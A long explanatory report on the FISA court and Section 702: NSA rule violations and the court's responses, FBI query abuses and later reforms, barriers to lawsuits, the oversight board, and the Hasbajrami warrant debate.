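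RISAA also lets certain members of Congress and their staff attend the court's proceedings. The Justice Department's rules bar them from taking notes and from attending some parts. Two senior senators objected to these restrictions in November 2025. Observers who cannot see the underlying evidence are unlikely to catch a false statement.

An amicus in the Page case could have helped even without seeing the FBI's files. The claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on Steele's reports, and the amicus could have pressed the FBI for corroboration, which it did not have. But an amicus who asked about Page's work for the other agency would probably have received the same wrong answer as the Justice Department's lawyer. The amicus would have needed access to the FBI's case file to discover the error.

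The problem may soon affect many more cases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government will generally need an individual order for each target if Congress does not restore Section 702 before the court's current approval expires in March 2027. There would then be no yearly review for RISAA's rule on amici to cover, and the court would again rely mostly on applications that only the government had seen.

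## What has the court done when agencies broke its rules?

The FISA court has usually let an agency's surveillance program continue after the agency broke the rules, but under tighter conditions. The fullest evidence comes from three declassified episodes, all at the NSA. In each, the government itself reported the violations, which in two cases had gone on for more than two years. The court then had to decide how much to trust the agency that had misinformed it.

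### Phone records, 2009

In May 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA a daily copy of their call records. Most of the records were about people whom nobody suspected of anything, so the court let the NSA search them using a phone number only if specific facts supported a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to the terrorism targets named in the order.

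The NSA broke this rule every day from the start. It kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and a computer compared the list with the incoming records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), written by Judge Reggie Walton, reports that in January 2009 only 1,935 of the list's 17,835 numbers (11%) had passed the suspicion test. Analysts were supposed to follow up a match only if the number had passed, but the comparison itself was a search that the court had forbidden.

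The court had not noticed because the NSA had told it the opposite. In August 2006 the agency reported that the list contained 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had met the standard. The government gave a similar description in every later report through December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, but nobody who knew the program corrected it. The agency later said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

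NSA staff had apparently believed that the rule covered only "archived" records, not those that had just arrived, and the NSA's lawyers had approved the alert list on much the same basis. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive a record, so it could have avoided the rule whenever it liked. An agency that ran an AI system over incoming messages could make the same argument about messages that it had not yet archived.

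The government notified the court of the problem on January 15, 2009. Two weeks later the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded to know who in the executive branch had known about it and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings or a referral to investigators. The U.S. government (2009) admitted that its descriptions had been inaccurate but argued that the court should leave its order unchanged because the NSA was already fixing the problem.

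Walton had reason to doubt the fixes. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately. One analyst then failed to install the new version, and two others used 280 unchecked numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new software in place. In a separate matter, the NSA found that a filter meant to prevent excess collection had not worked since its site opened six months earlier. Walton concluded that the court "cannot accept the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that a problem is solved.

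On March 2, 2009, Walton ruled that the NSA had violated the search rules so often that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively". He still let the agency continue collecting the records, because the government insisted that they were vital to national security. But the NSA now had to ask the court to approve each intelligence search separately, unless it needed immediate access to counter an imminent threat to someone's life, in which case it had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. Before regular searches could resume, the government had to review the whole system, swear that any technical fix had been tested and worked, and explain the program's value. In almost three years, the only results the government had cited were 275 reports to the FBI and the three preliminary investigations they led to.

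More violations emerged while these limits were in force. In April the NSA found that analysts were still searching and storing the records improperly. In June the government revealed that the NSA had put some search results in a database open to other intelligence agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarizes court cases. The court kept renewing the program and added conditions.

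### Bundled messages, 2011

Section 702 forbids the NSA from intentionally collecting messages it knows are entirely between people in the United States. The agency gets most of its Section 702 internet data from service providers, but in 2011 about 9% came from "upstream" collection, which intercepts traffic as it crosses the internet's main cables. Upstream collection also captured messages that merely mentioned a target's email address or other identifier, a practice called "abouts" collection.

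The court had approved this collection on the understanding that the NSA was collecting individual messages, and that acquiring wholly domestic ones was only "theoretically possible". On May 2, 2011, the government sent the court a letter, which it called a "clarification", disclosing that the NSA was in fact collecting internet "transactions", which could each contain many separate messages. If any message in a transaction mentioned a target, the NSA collected the whole transaction, because its equipment generally could not distinguish transactions containing one message from those containing several. The NSA had been doing this since before the court first approved Section 702 collection in 2008.

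Judge John Bates asked how many domestic messages the NSA was collecting. The agency's staff manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions it had collected in six months. About 10% of the sample, or 5,081 transactions, were bundles. Ten of these contained at least one wholly domestic message, and the staff could not classify another 224 even after intensive review. From this sample, the NSA estimated that it was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles containing domestic messages each year.

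The NSA first left single messages out of this analysis and never produced an estimate for them. It said only that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than among bundles. Bates therefore applied the bundle rate, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.2%, to roughly 12 million single messages. The result was 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year, which is best read as an upper limit. Bates also estimated that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of other messages a year that involved Americans or people in the United States and had no direct connection to a target.

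The government argued that the protected messages were a tiny share of the 26.5 million transactions it collected upstream each year. Judge Bates wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 3, 2011 that tens of thousands was still "a very large number". He accepted the NSA's method of choosing targets but found that its rules for handling bundles of messages violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA planned to keep most bundles for at least five years, unmarked, where any analyst might come across an American's email.

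Bates also wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major program. The first concerned the phone records, and the second concerned a program that had collected records of internet communications since 2004. Virtually every record that program generated included some data the court had not authorized.

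The court gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop collecting the affected bundles. Under the government's plan to fix it, the NSA would put the riskiest bundles in a restricted store, where specially trained analysts would check them and destroy any that contained a wholly domestic message. The NSA would mark bundles that left the store and delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Analysts would still not be allowed to search upstream data using terms tied to Americans. Bates approved the plan in a second *Memorandum Opinion* on November 30.

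In the October ruling, Bates also let the NSA begin making U.S.-person queries of all Section 702 data except upstream data. The agency's earlier procedures had effectively banned such queries of any Section 702 data. The remaining ban on querying upstream data became the rule at issue in 2016.

### Prohibited searches, 2016 and 2017

The government needed the court to approve its next yearly package by October 26, 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on October 4. On October 24, government lawyers told the court orally that NSA analysts had been making U.S.-person queries of upstream data far more often than the agency had disclosed.

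The NSA's inspector general and its compliance office were both examining these searches, but nobody mentioned their reviews at the October 4 hearing. The inspector general's first study covered only three months of 2015, a limited set of Americans' identifiers and some of the relevant computer systems. Early results from other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period examined. The public version of the ruling omits the number of improper searches the reviewers found. At a second hearing, on October 26, Collyer blamed the late disclosure on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue", according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017).

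The NSA attributed most of the violations to human error, but the design of its systems made errors likely. Some search tools covered several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Other tools did not feed into the NSA's system for auditing searches, so reviews missed the searches made with them. In March 2017, almost five months after the disclosure, the agency was still trying to identify every tool that could search the data. In April it reported that it had mislabeled some upstream messages as coming from service providers, which probably exposed them to searches that the rules prohibited.

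Collyer extended the court's deadline to January 31. The government then asked for an extension to May 26 but got one only to April 28. On March 30 it offered to give up "abouts" collection. The NSA would limit upstream collection to messages to or from a target and destroy the raw upstream data it had collected up to March 17, though it could keep finished intelligence reports, transcripts and some other records based on that data. Collyer approved the plan on April 26. RISAA later made the ban on "abouts" collection permanent, and staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2026 that the practice had not resumed.

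Critics thought the court had been too lenient. The blog emptywheel argued that the NSA should have shut the system down by 2015 instead of letting the prohibited searches continue for about two more years. It also complained that Collyer had not considered appointing an outside lawyer and had accepted the new limits without testing whether they would work. The first criticism applies more to the NSA than to Collyer, who did not know the scale of the problem until October 2016. The criticism about testing is harder to answer, because Walton had insisted on proof of testing in 2009 after seeing earlier fixes fail.

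### Why the court depends on the agencies

*FISA Violations*, a summary of the court's complaints, points out that the court cannot independently check compliance and must rely on the government to report violations. Walton acknowledged in 2009 that for a program of that size the court "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor itself. The agencies did report these violations, which counts in their favor, but the court cannot know how many others it has missed.

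The phone-records affair suggests that ordinary oversight can miss a great deal. The NSA discovered that a second tool had been making forbidden searches since 2006 only after its director ordered an engineering review of the whole system. Through a similar review, the agency found the excess collection of internet records, which had gone on for years despite repeated assurances to the court. Regular reports and renewals had not exposed the violations in either program, but the agency found them quickly once it traced where the data went.

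Once the court knows about a violation, it has considerable power, because the agencies need its approval again. The phone-records order had to be renewed every few months, and Section 702 certifications come up every year. At each renewal, a judge can ask questions, shorten an extension or refuse to sign. The best example is from 2017, when the government abandoned "abouts" collection, which it had defended for years, a month before a deadline that the judge had refused to extend any further.

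The threat is weaker than it looks, though, because under the statute the previous year's Section 702 certifications stay in force while the court considers the new ones. In 2011 Bates took more than five months to rule, and the collection he eventually found partly unconstitutional continued throughout. In 2016 and 2017 the old certifications lasted an extra six months. Only a final refusal stops collection. Judges have been reluctant to go that far when officials swear that a program is vital, and they have no easy way to check that claim either.

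The yearly review also exists only while Congress keeps Section 702 in force. The law lapsed for the first time in June 2026 after a House vote failed, as DiMolfetta (2026) had expected in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Supporters hoped in November to revive it through the annual defense bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*.

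### What the compliance rate leaves out

By the government's own assessments, the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time between 2021 and 2024, and the FBI at least 99.96%. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board took these figures from reports by the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The rates for December 2018 to May 2021 were about the same.

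These are good results, but they measure only whether the agencies chose proper targets. Even an error rate of 0.18% would mean about 630 mistakes among the roughly 350,000 targets of 2025. The rate also includes only the mistakes that someone found.

The main limitation of the targeting rate is that it covers only the choice of target. In 2011 the NSA could have chosen every target correctly and still collected tens of thousands of domestic messages, because the problem was how its equipment captured traffic. Bates approved the targeting rules in the same ruling in which he found the handling of bundled messages unconstitutional. The improper searches of 2015 and 2016 came after collection, so they would not have lowered the rate either. The rate also doesn't reflect incidental collection, which is lawful.

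An AI system could likewise score well on compliance and still seriously violate the rules. If an agency reported that 99.9% of its AI searches had a properly approved purpose, the figure would not show how much the system read to run those searches, what it kept or who saw the results.

### What happens to the people responsible

None of the three rulings punished an individual. Walton had raised the possibility of contempt in January 2009, but his March order dealt only with the data and the reports the government had to give the court. In 2011 Bates noted that it is a crime to conduct electronic surveillance that no statute authorizes, or to knowingly use the information it produces, but he left that issue for a separate order.

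Prosecution is possible when one person's dishonesty can be proved. The FBI lawyer who altered an email in the Carter Page case pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement and received a year's probation. The NSA broke a court order for years, but it was harder to show that any one person had lied. Many people handled the false description of the alert list, and the agency said its technical staff and its lawyers had misunderstood each other's terms.

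RISAA added disciplinary rules in 2024, mainly in response to the FBI's widespread improper searches of Section 702 data. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff, the FBI now imposes increasingly serious consequences for repeated violations. It also grades the leaders of each field office on how well they monitor compliance, and the grade affects their bonuses and chances of promotion.

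Discipline can also discourage searches that an agent ought to make. Government officials told the board's staff that the FBI ran fewer U.S.-person queries partly because of paperwork, weariness with audits, and fear of professional reprisals for mistakes. The staff worried that agents might therefore miss real threats. The measures the staff describe cover the FBI, whereas the three episodes above took place at the NSA.

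### Why the people under surveillance can rarely sue

Someone whose home the police search illegally can sue the officers, but someone under intelligence surveillance usually cannot sue, because a plaintiff must first show an injury and the government keeps its targets secret.

The leading case is Clapper v. Amnesty International USA, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 2013. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly talked to people abroad whom the government was likely to target. Some had started traveling overseas to speak in person. The Court ruled that they could not sue because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages or that interception was "certainly impending". The money they had spent on precautions did not count as an injury, because they had chosen to spend it on a fear they could not substantiate.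 The majority said the law could still be challenged, because the FISA court reviewed the program and criminal defendants would receive notice if prosecutors used the evidence. But the Justice Department did not start telling defendants when evidence came from Section 702 until later that year.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, got further than the plaintiffs in Clapper. It argued that its traffic was so vast and widespread that upstream collection must have captured some of it, and in 2017 an appeals court let the case proceed. Wikimedia later filed Collyer's opinion as an exhibit. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would harm national security. In 2021 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear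 it in 2023.

FISA lets a judge examine surveillance evidence in private and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. In 2022 the Supreme Court held in FBI v. Fazaga that this procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege, so plaintiffs cannot use it to get around the privilege. Criminal defendants are therefore best placed to bring a challenge, but the government notifies very few of them of the surveillance.

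### The outside watchdog

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is meant to make up for some of this secrecy. Its staff can read classified material and question the agencies, and much of what the public knows about Section 702 comes from the board's 2014 and 2023 reports on it. The board can only recommend changes, so its influence depends on its credibility.

President Trump dismissed two of the board's members without cause, and a court case over the dismissals was still under way in November 2026, according to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026). The board's 2026 report on Section 702 lists only one member, Beth Williams. The full board had approved the project in December 2024, but by the time the staff finished the report, the board had too few members to vote on it. The staff published it under a policy the board had adopted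 in October 2024 for such a situation.

The staff was briefed by all the agencies involved and had a large amount of classified material, so the report's factual findings deserve weight. Its overall judgments, including that the recent reforms have improved privacy and compliance, are less reliable than if the full board had voted on them. In 2023 the members disagreed about how strictly to limit searches for Americans' messages, and Williams was one of two who dissented. For the 2026 report, the board had no members on the other side to write a dissent.

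## Have minimization and search rules protected Americans' data?

The FBI's search rules protected Americans poorly until about 2021, when agents were still searching for information about protesters, political donors and members of Congress without good reason to expect to find foreign intelligence. The yearly number of searches has since fallen by more than 99%, and auditors now find few violations. The improvement is real, but the people who approve and audit the searches all work for the executive branch.

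### What agencies may keep and share

FISA requires procedures "reasonably designed" to limit how much private information about Americans the agencies acquire and keep, and to prohibit them from sharing it. The procedures must also be consistent with the government's need to obtain and share foreign intelligence, so every rule has an exception for useful information.

Retention limits also have exceptions. Each agency has a time limit for raw data, such as the two years that Judge Bates approved for the NSA's upstream data. An agency may keep a message longer if an analyst identifies it as foreign intelligence, and may have to preserve material for a court case. Finished reports can also outlast the data behind them, as they did when the NSA destroyed its older upstream data in 2017.

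The legal standard is stricter for information about Americans than for information about foreigners. Information about a foreigner only has to relate to a threat or to foreign affairs, while information about an American has to be necessary for dealing with that threat or those affairs. In February 2025 the FISA court rejected the NSA's and CIA's proposed rules for the new drug-trafficking certification because they did not properly account for this difference. The court predicted that the agencies would collect a lot of information about Americans' drug crimes that might help prosecutors but was not necessary for countering international trafficking.

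The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April. According to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the court also ordered the government to hand over random samples of searches, with the written reasons and the results. This lets the court check some searches itself instead of relying only on the government's summaries.

When an agency shares a report, it can mask a U.S. person's name with a label such as "named U.S. person #1." An official at another agency who wants the name asks the agency that wrote the report. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests, up from 12,873 in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. Since companies count as U.S. persons, many of those identities may have belonged to organizations under attack. The total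 counts identities, not requests, and excludes names that analysts included from the start.

Masking doesn't hide an American's name from people who can search the raw data. The main protection against them is the rule on when they may search.

### The three-part test for a search

Under the FBI's court-approved procedures, a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) divides this test into three parts.

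- Purpose. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence. Looking up a romantic interest would fail.
- Justification. The agent must have specific facts that make the search likely to succeed. In the case of the Ohio professor, emails with a targeted official might be enough, but a general wish to check the professor's background would not.
- Design. The search must avoid retrieving unnecessary material. The professor's email address would probably pass, while a common surname on its own would bring up strangers' messages.

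Even a typing mistake can break the rules. If an agent misspells the professor's address, the search fails the second part because the agent has no facts suggesting that the misspelled address will lead to foreign intelligence.

The test concerns what the search is likely to find. Unlike an individual FISA order, it doesn't require any suspicion of the American, so the FBI may, for example, search for the possible victim of a foreign hacker.

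### How the FBI broke the rules

Justice Department reviewers found few serious problems in the first years of Section 702. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, and they blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the test for a proper search. Some agents were using Section 702 data to vet people for damaging information without considering whether each search was justified.

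A tool for running "batch jobs" made these mistakes much larger by letting an agent search for a long list of people at once and give one reason for all of them. Auditors may also count a whole batch as improper if only some of its terms fail, so the number of violations can exceed the number of people the FBI had no good reason to search for.

In October 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents were applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court saw "a serious risk of unwarranted intrusion" into the private communications of many Americans. It also objected that the FBI, unlike the other three agencies with access to raw Section 702 data, did not require its staff to write down why a search for an American was justified.

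In 2019, the FBI added a step requiring written reasons, but serious violations continued. According to DOJ OIG, agents ran batch searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for members of Congress and for people suspected of involvement in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. An online encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, reports more than 20,000 searches for people affiliated with groups suspected in the attack.

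In May 2023 the government released a court opinion from the previous year that disclosed roughly 278,000 improper FBI searches. The court had been complaining for years by then. In November 2020 it wrote that the problem was more widespread than it had believed, and in September 2021 it called the FBI's reading of the test "unreasonably lenient". But it kept approving the program, as it had after the NSA's violations.

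### Making agents opt in

Until the summer of 2021, an agent who searched several FBI databases at once also searched Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it, so some agents searched the data without knowing it. The FBI had chosen this default to keep agents from missing a threat.

The FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default in June and August 2021, on orders from the Justice Department's leadership. Agents now have to select that data deliberately, and the software can remind them when they have left it out.

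The FBI ran 3,171,012 U.S.-person queries between January and June 2021 and 223,041 over the rest of the year, a 93% drop. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board point to two causes besides the new default. Almost all of the queries in the first half came from several large batches run by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. In June the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries. The drop is therefore weak evidence of the effect of the new default alone.

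The yearly totals are better for comparison. ODNI counts a repeated search term only once, which probably explains why its total for 2021 is lower than the sum of the two half-year figures.

| Twelve months to November | FBI U.S.-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Searches fell by 86% between 2020 and 2022, leaving out 2021 because the Russian case inflated that year's total. Some of that fall must be due to the rules on batches and written reasons, but the new default probably had a large effect. In April 2022, the FISA court called the default the "only apparent explanation" for a steep drop over a few months. However, the court was comparing two periods within 2021, so the Russian searches may have exaggerated the drop.

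Figures for searches about foreigners might have helped to separate the causes, but the FBI told the board's staff that it could not reconstruct them because it had shut down a critical system and lost personnel.

Some evidence also suggests that the remaining searches were better justified. The FBI's internal auditors checked 2,159 searches from the year to March 2021 and found that 82% met the test. Of 558 searches they checked from July 2021 to March 2022, 96% did. Both samples included searches of data from individual FISA orders, and by the second period the FBI had also introduced new training and approval of large batches of searches.

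### Written reasons, approvals and audits

The FBI had to change its software several times before the rule requiring written reasons worked. In the 2019 version, agents could run a search first and then choose a reason from a menu before reading the messages. The court doubted that a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts, so in autumn 2021 the FBI made agents type an explanation. Some agents still managed to read the results without entering one. Since September 2023, the software has required the explanation before it runs the search.

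RISAA wrote most of the FBI's reforms into law in 2024 and added some new ones. The table separates the rules that people have to follow from the settings built into the software.

| Reform | Rule or software setting | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents opt in to Section 702 data (2021) | Software setting, later required by RISAA | Far fewer accidental searches |
| A lawyer approves large batches (2021) and all batches (2023) | Rule | Two improper batch searches found between September 2023 and the 2025 review, against tens of thousands in 2019–2021 |
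| Agents type a reason (2021), and must do so before searching (2023) | Rule, enforced by software | The share of reviewed searches failing the test fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and below 1% after RISAA |
| Senior officials or lawyers approve sensitive searches (2022) | Rule, with software prompts | No sensitive search found to fail the test in RISAA's first year, but nine lacked the right approval |
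| Someone approves every U.S.-person query (2024) | Rule, with software prompts | 49 other searches lacked a lawyer's approval in the first year |
| The Justice Department audits every identified U.S.-person query (2024) | Rule | Earlier detection of mistakes |
| Agents may not search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions (2024) | Rule, with a software block | No improper searches reported since |

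DOJ OIG did not try to measure the effect of each reform, because the FBI introduced so many within a few years. The result for batches is impressive, but agents also ran far fewer of them, with 170 in the year to February 2023 and only 29 between September 2023 and May 2025.

Software settings are most reliable when they block an action completely. If an agent selects "evidence of a crime" as the only purpose of a search, the system blocks the search. The approval rules are easier to break. The software has boxes for who approved a search and when, but the approval form is separate, so an agent can fill in the boxes without the right approval.

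RISAA lets a supervisor approve an ordinary search for an American, but the FBI requires approval from one of its lawyers. After RISAA passed, the FBI dropped a special approval category for academics, but a lawyer must still approve a search for the Ohio professor because the professor is American.

### How much the compliance rate covers

Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as U.S.-person queries between April 2024 and April 2025. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the compliance rate at 98.66%. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports 127 violations, which works out to a compliance rate of 98.60%.

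Most of the violations were minor. In 37 cases the agent mistyped a search term, and in 13 the search was too broad, usually because the agent forgot to apply a limit that a lawyer had approved. Another 49 searches met the test but lacked a lawyer's approval, and 23 of those came in the first two months of the new rule. Only 18 searches, or 0.2%, lacked a sufficient factual basis.

These figures cover one year, and DOJ OIG relied on the department's judgments instead of examining individual searches itself. The department's lawyers are independent of the FBI, but they can't log in to its search systems. They work from records the FBI sends them and can ask agents for more information.

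The rate also depends on whether agents correctly label searches about Americans. In 2021, reviewers found more than 60,000 labeling mistakes, over 90% of which treated an American as a foreigner. After RISAA, reviewers found 66 searches for Americans among roughly 11,000 that agents had labeled as being about foreigners. At that rate, the audit of U.S.-person queries would miss about 600 searches for Americans in every 100,000 labeled this way. The true mislabeling rate could be quite different, because one agent with outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 mistakes.

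One employee deliberately mislabeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. The audit also missed searches made with a filter tool, the use of which the FBI did not count as a search until 2025.

By November 2024 the FBI had considered more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedures. It found negligence in six, and it suspended those employees' access to the data and retrained them. It had referred another employee for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct over searches for members of media organizations. DOJ OIG found that suspension is not automatic and that officials sometimes waive it, for example after a typing mistake. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, however, says that anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access to raw FISA data pending review.

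RISAA's requirement that the Justice Department audit every search expired by April 20, 2026. DOJ OIG had recommended that the audits continue anyway, and the FBI said it would keep working with the department to review all U.S.-person queries. However, the FBI's own audit office lost its separate status in 2025 and had more than a dozen vacancies during the review. The software default will keep working without auditors, but catching a badly justified search requires someone to read the justification.

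### Searches for politicians, journalists and religious leaders

The FBI ran 227 sensitive searches in 2024, about 4% of its U.S.-person queries, and 839 in 2025, about 11%. A search is sensitive if it is for a political, media or religious organization, or for a person connected with one. The deputy director must approve sensitive searches that concern politics or the media, while a lawyer can approve those that concern religion.

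The FBI told staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had not formally studied the increase, but suggested that agents had greater operational need and understood the requirements better. The increase would be less worrying if agents had become more willing to seek approval than if the FBI had taken a greater interest in politicians and journalists. The published totals do not show which happened.

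DOJ OIG reports 1,075 sensitive searches in the year to April 2025, more than the board's staff reported for either year. The OIG count may include repeats, and it also includes other searches that the FBI chose to treat as sensitive.

Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told investigators that he read each request closely and refused several. Other witnesses said that he sometimes sent requests back for changes, and one recalled two or three refusals. Nobody can check these accounts, because the FBI records only the requests it approves. DOJ OIG recommended recording refusals too, and said a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI declined, saying that this would take resources without further protecting privacy. Without those records, outsiders can't calculate an approval rate or see examples of requests the deputy director considers unjustified.

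RISAA bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches, but the approver may still come from outside the FBI. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. The FBI says it appointed him to a career position through its usual process and that its only political appointee is the director. Bongino declined to speak to the investigators.

### Is internal approval enough?

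DOJ OIG concluded that the FBI no longer appears to be carrying out widespread improper searches for Americans, and the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board agree. In March 2025, the FISA court also thought the FBI seemed to be applying the test better.

Critics object that no judge approves these searches. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Decoding 702* that the FBI uses a foreign intelligence law for domestic surveillance, and that secrecy hides how it uses this power and against whom. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has long let the government evade privacy protections. Guariglia (2026) reports in *Keep Pushing* that in April 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers insisted on a warrant based on probable cause as their minimum condition for renewing Section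 702.

Critics also worry about who is in charge. In June 2026 President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Josh Richman, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, called Pulte "entirely unqualified" and argued that the appointment made reform more urgent. Richman added that people whose messages the FBI reads have few ways of finding out.

The reforms were well suited to the problems auditors had found. Most of the known violations came from misunderstandings, careless batch searches and a bad default setting, which an internal lawyer can correct as well as a judge can. Auditors can also question the agent and ask for case records, whereas a judge who hears only the government usually has to accept its account.

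But the reforms offer much less protection against searches that the FBI's leaders want. The approving lawyer works for the FBI, and the Justice Department's auditors answer to the same Attorney General as the FBI. The audit can catch an agent who ignores the rules, but it is a weaker check if senior officials agree to interpret the rules loosely. According to the court, the FBI did interpret them loosely until at least 2021.

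The test also leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. Witnesses told DOJ OIG that many searches return nothing. A reasonable search can find nothing, but if most searches find nothing, reviewers may be accepting weak reasons for expecting intelligence. An outsider would need to read the justifications alongside the results to find out. Dreid (2025), in *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs*, reported that a Washington think tank sued the Justice Department over records of an FBI compliance audit in October 2025.

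### Are agents avoiding proper searches?

A fall in searches is good for privacy if agents have stopped running unnecessary ones, but staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board fear that agents may also be missing threats. The staff say that searches for Americans have helped to prevent threats to lives and infrastructure since 2023. They think the default explains much of the fall up to 2022, but not the later fall, which includes a 90% drop between 2023 and 2024.

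Witnesses gave DOJ OIG the same explanations that officials gave the board's staff: paperwork, audits and fear of discipline. Some employees call the penalties for mistakes "FISA jail". Approval for sensitive searches has sometimes taken weeks or months.

The evidence that this has harmed investigations is thin. None of the interviewees who run searches admitted to being reluctant, though they had heard that colleagues were. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the cause of the decline. Since June 2023, one medium-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches, even those about foreigners. Its staff said the work was manageable and they liked having a record to protect them if someone later questioned a search.

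Searches also rose by 34% in 2025, so agents may be getting used to the rules. Some of the increase may have come from searches for evidence that the government had to give defendants in criminal cases, which rose from 113 to 1,081.

The Justice Department has heard anecdotally that some agents now read through Section 702 messages one by one instead of searching them. That would be slow and could be worse for privacy. An agent who reads all of a foreign official's mail may see messages from many Americans, while a search for the professor's address would bring up only the professor's messages.

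## What would a warrant rule add, and what would it miss?

A warrant rule would let someone outside the executive branch decide whether the government may search for an American's messages, which none of the FBI's reforms has done. It would help most with searches that the FBI's own leaders want. But the rule Congress has debated covers only communications collected under Section 702, and the government can get much of the same information from data it buys or collects overseas.

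### Is each search a separate intrusion?

Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. The main case, recounted in the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. The government disclosed only afterward that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. Hasbajrami withdrew the plea, failed to have the evidence excluded, pleaded guilty again and appealed.

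The Second Circuit appeals court (2019) held that the government had collected Hasbajrami's emails lawfully. The Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant to monitor foreigners abroad. Agents who are lawfully listening to one person also do not need another warrant for everyone who calls. The court applied this old wiretap rule to his emails with foreign targets.

The court treated later searches of the stored emails differently. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that police who lawfully take a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it, so lawful possession does not always permit a search. The size of the store also troubled the judges. By 2011 the agencies were collecting nearly 250 million emails a year, and analysts might not be reading them all as they arrived. The court thought searching such a store on the chance of finding something about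 one person looked "more like a general warrant", the open-ended search power that the Fourth Amendment was meant to end. Finally, although Section 702 forbids agents to target Americans, a search can assemble an American's messages just when agents are investigating that person.

The Second Circuit treated each search as a separate Fourth Amendment event that had to be reasonable in itself. It left open "when (if ever)" a search would need a warrant, because it knew too little about the searches in this case. At the hearing, the government's lawyers could not tell the judges whether anyone had searched for Hasbajrami.

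The case went back to the trial court, where Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall found that agents had run dozens of searches. In *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025), she reasoned that if a search is a separate event, it needs a warrant unless an exception applies. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which requires that the purpose go beyond ordinary law enforcement and that getting a warrant be likely to hinder the collection of time-sensitive information. Hall accepted that the searches met the first condition but not the second, because agents had searched over many months and the emails were already in storage, where nobody could delete them before agents got to them.

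Hall also ruled that the searches were unreasonable even if the exception applied. She still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. She limited the ruling to his case and declined to judge the rules that Congress has added since 2011.

The comparison with Riley is open to question because the police in that case needed a warrant to read anything on the phone, whereas an NSA analyst may read a foreign target's email from an American on the day it arrives. It is not obvious why reading the same email a year later should require a judge's approval. Hall answered that permission to intrude for one purpose does not carry over to another. The agency keeps the email to watch the foreigner, but a search for the American's name uses it to investigate the American.

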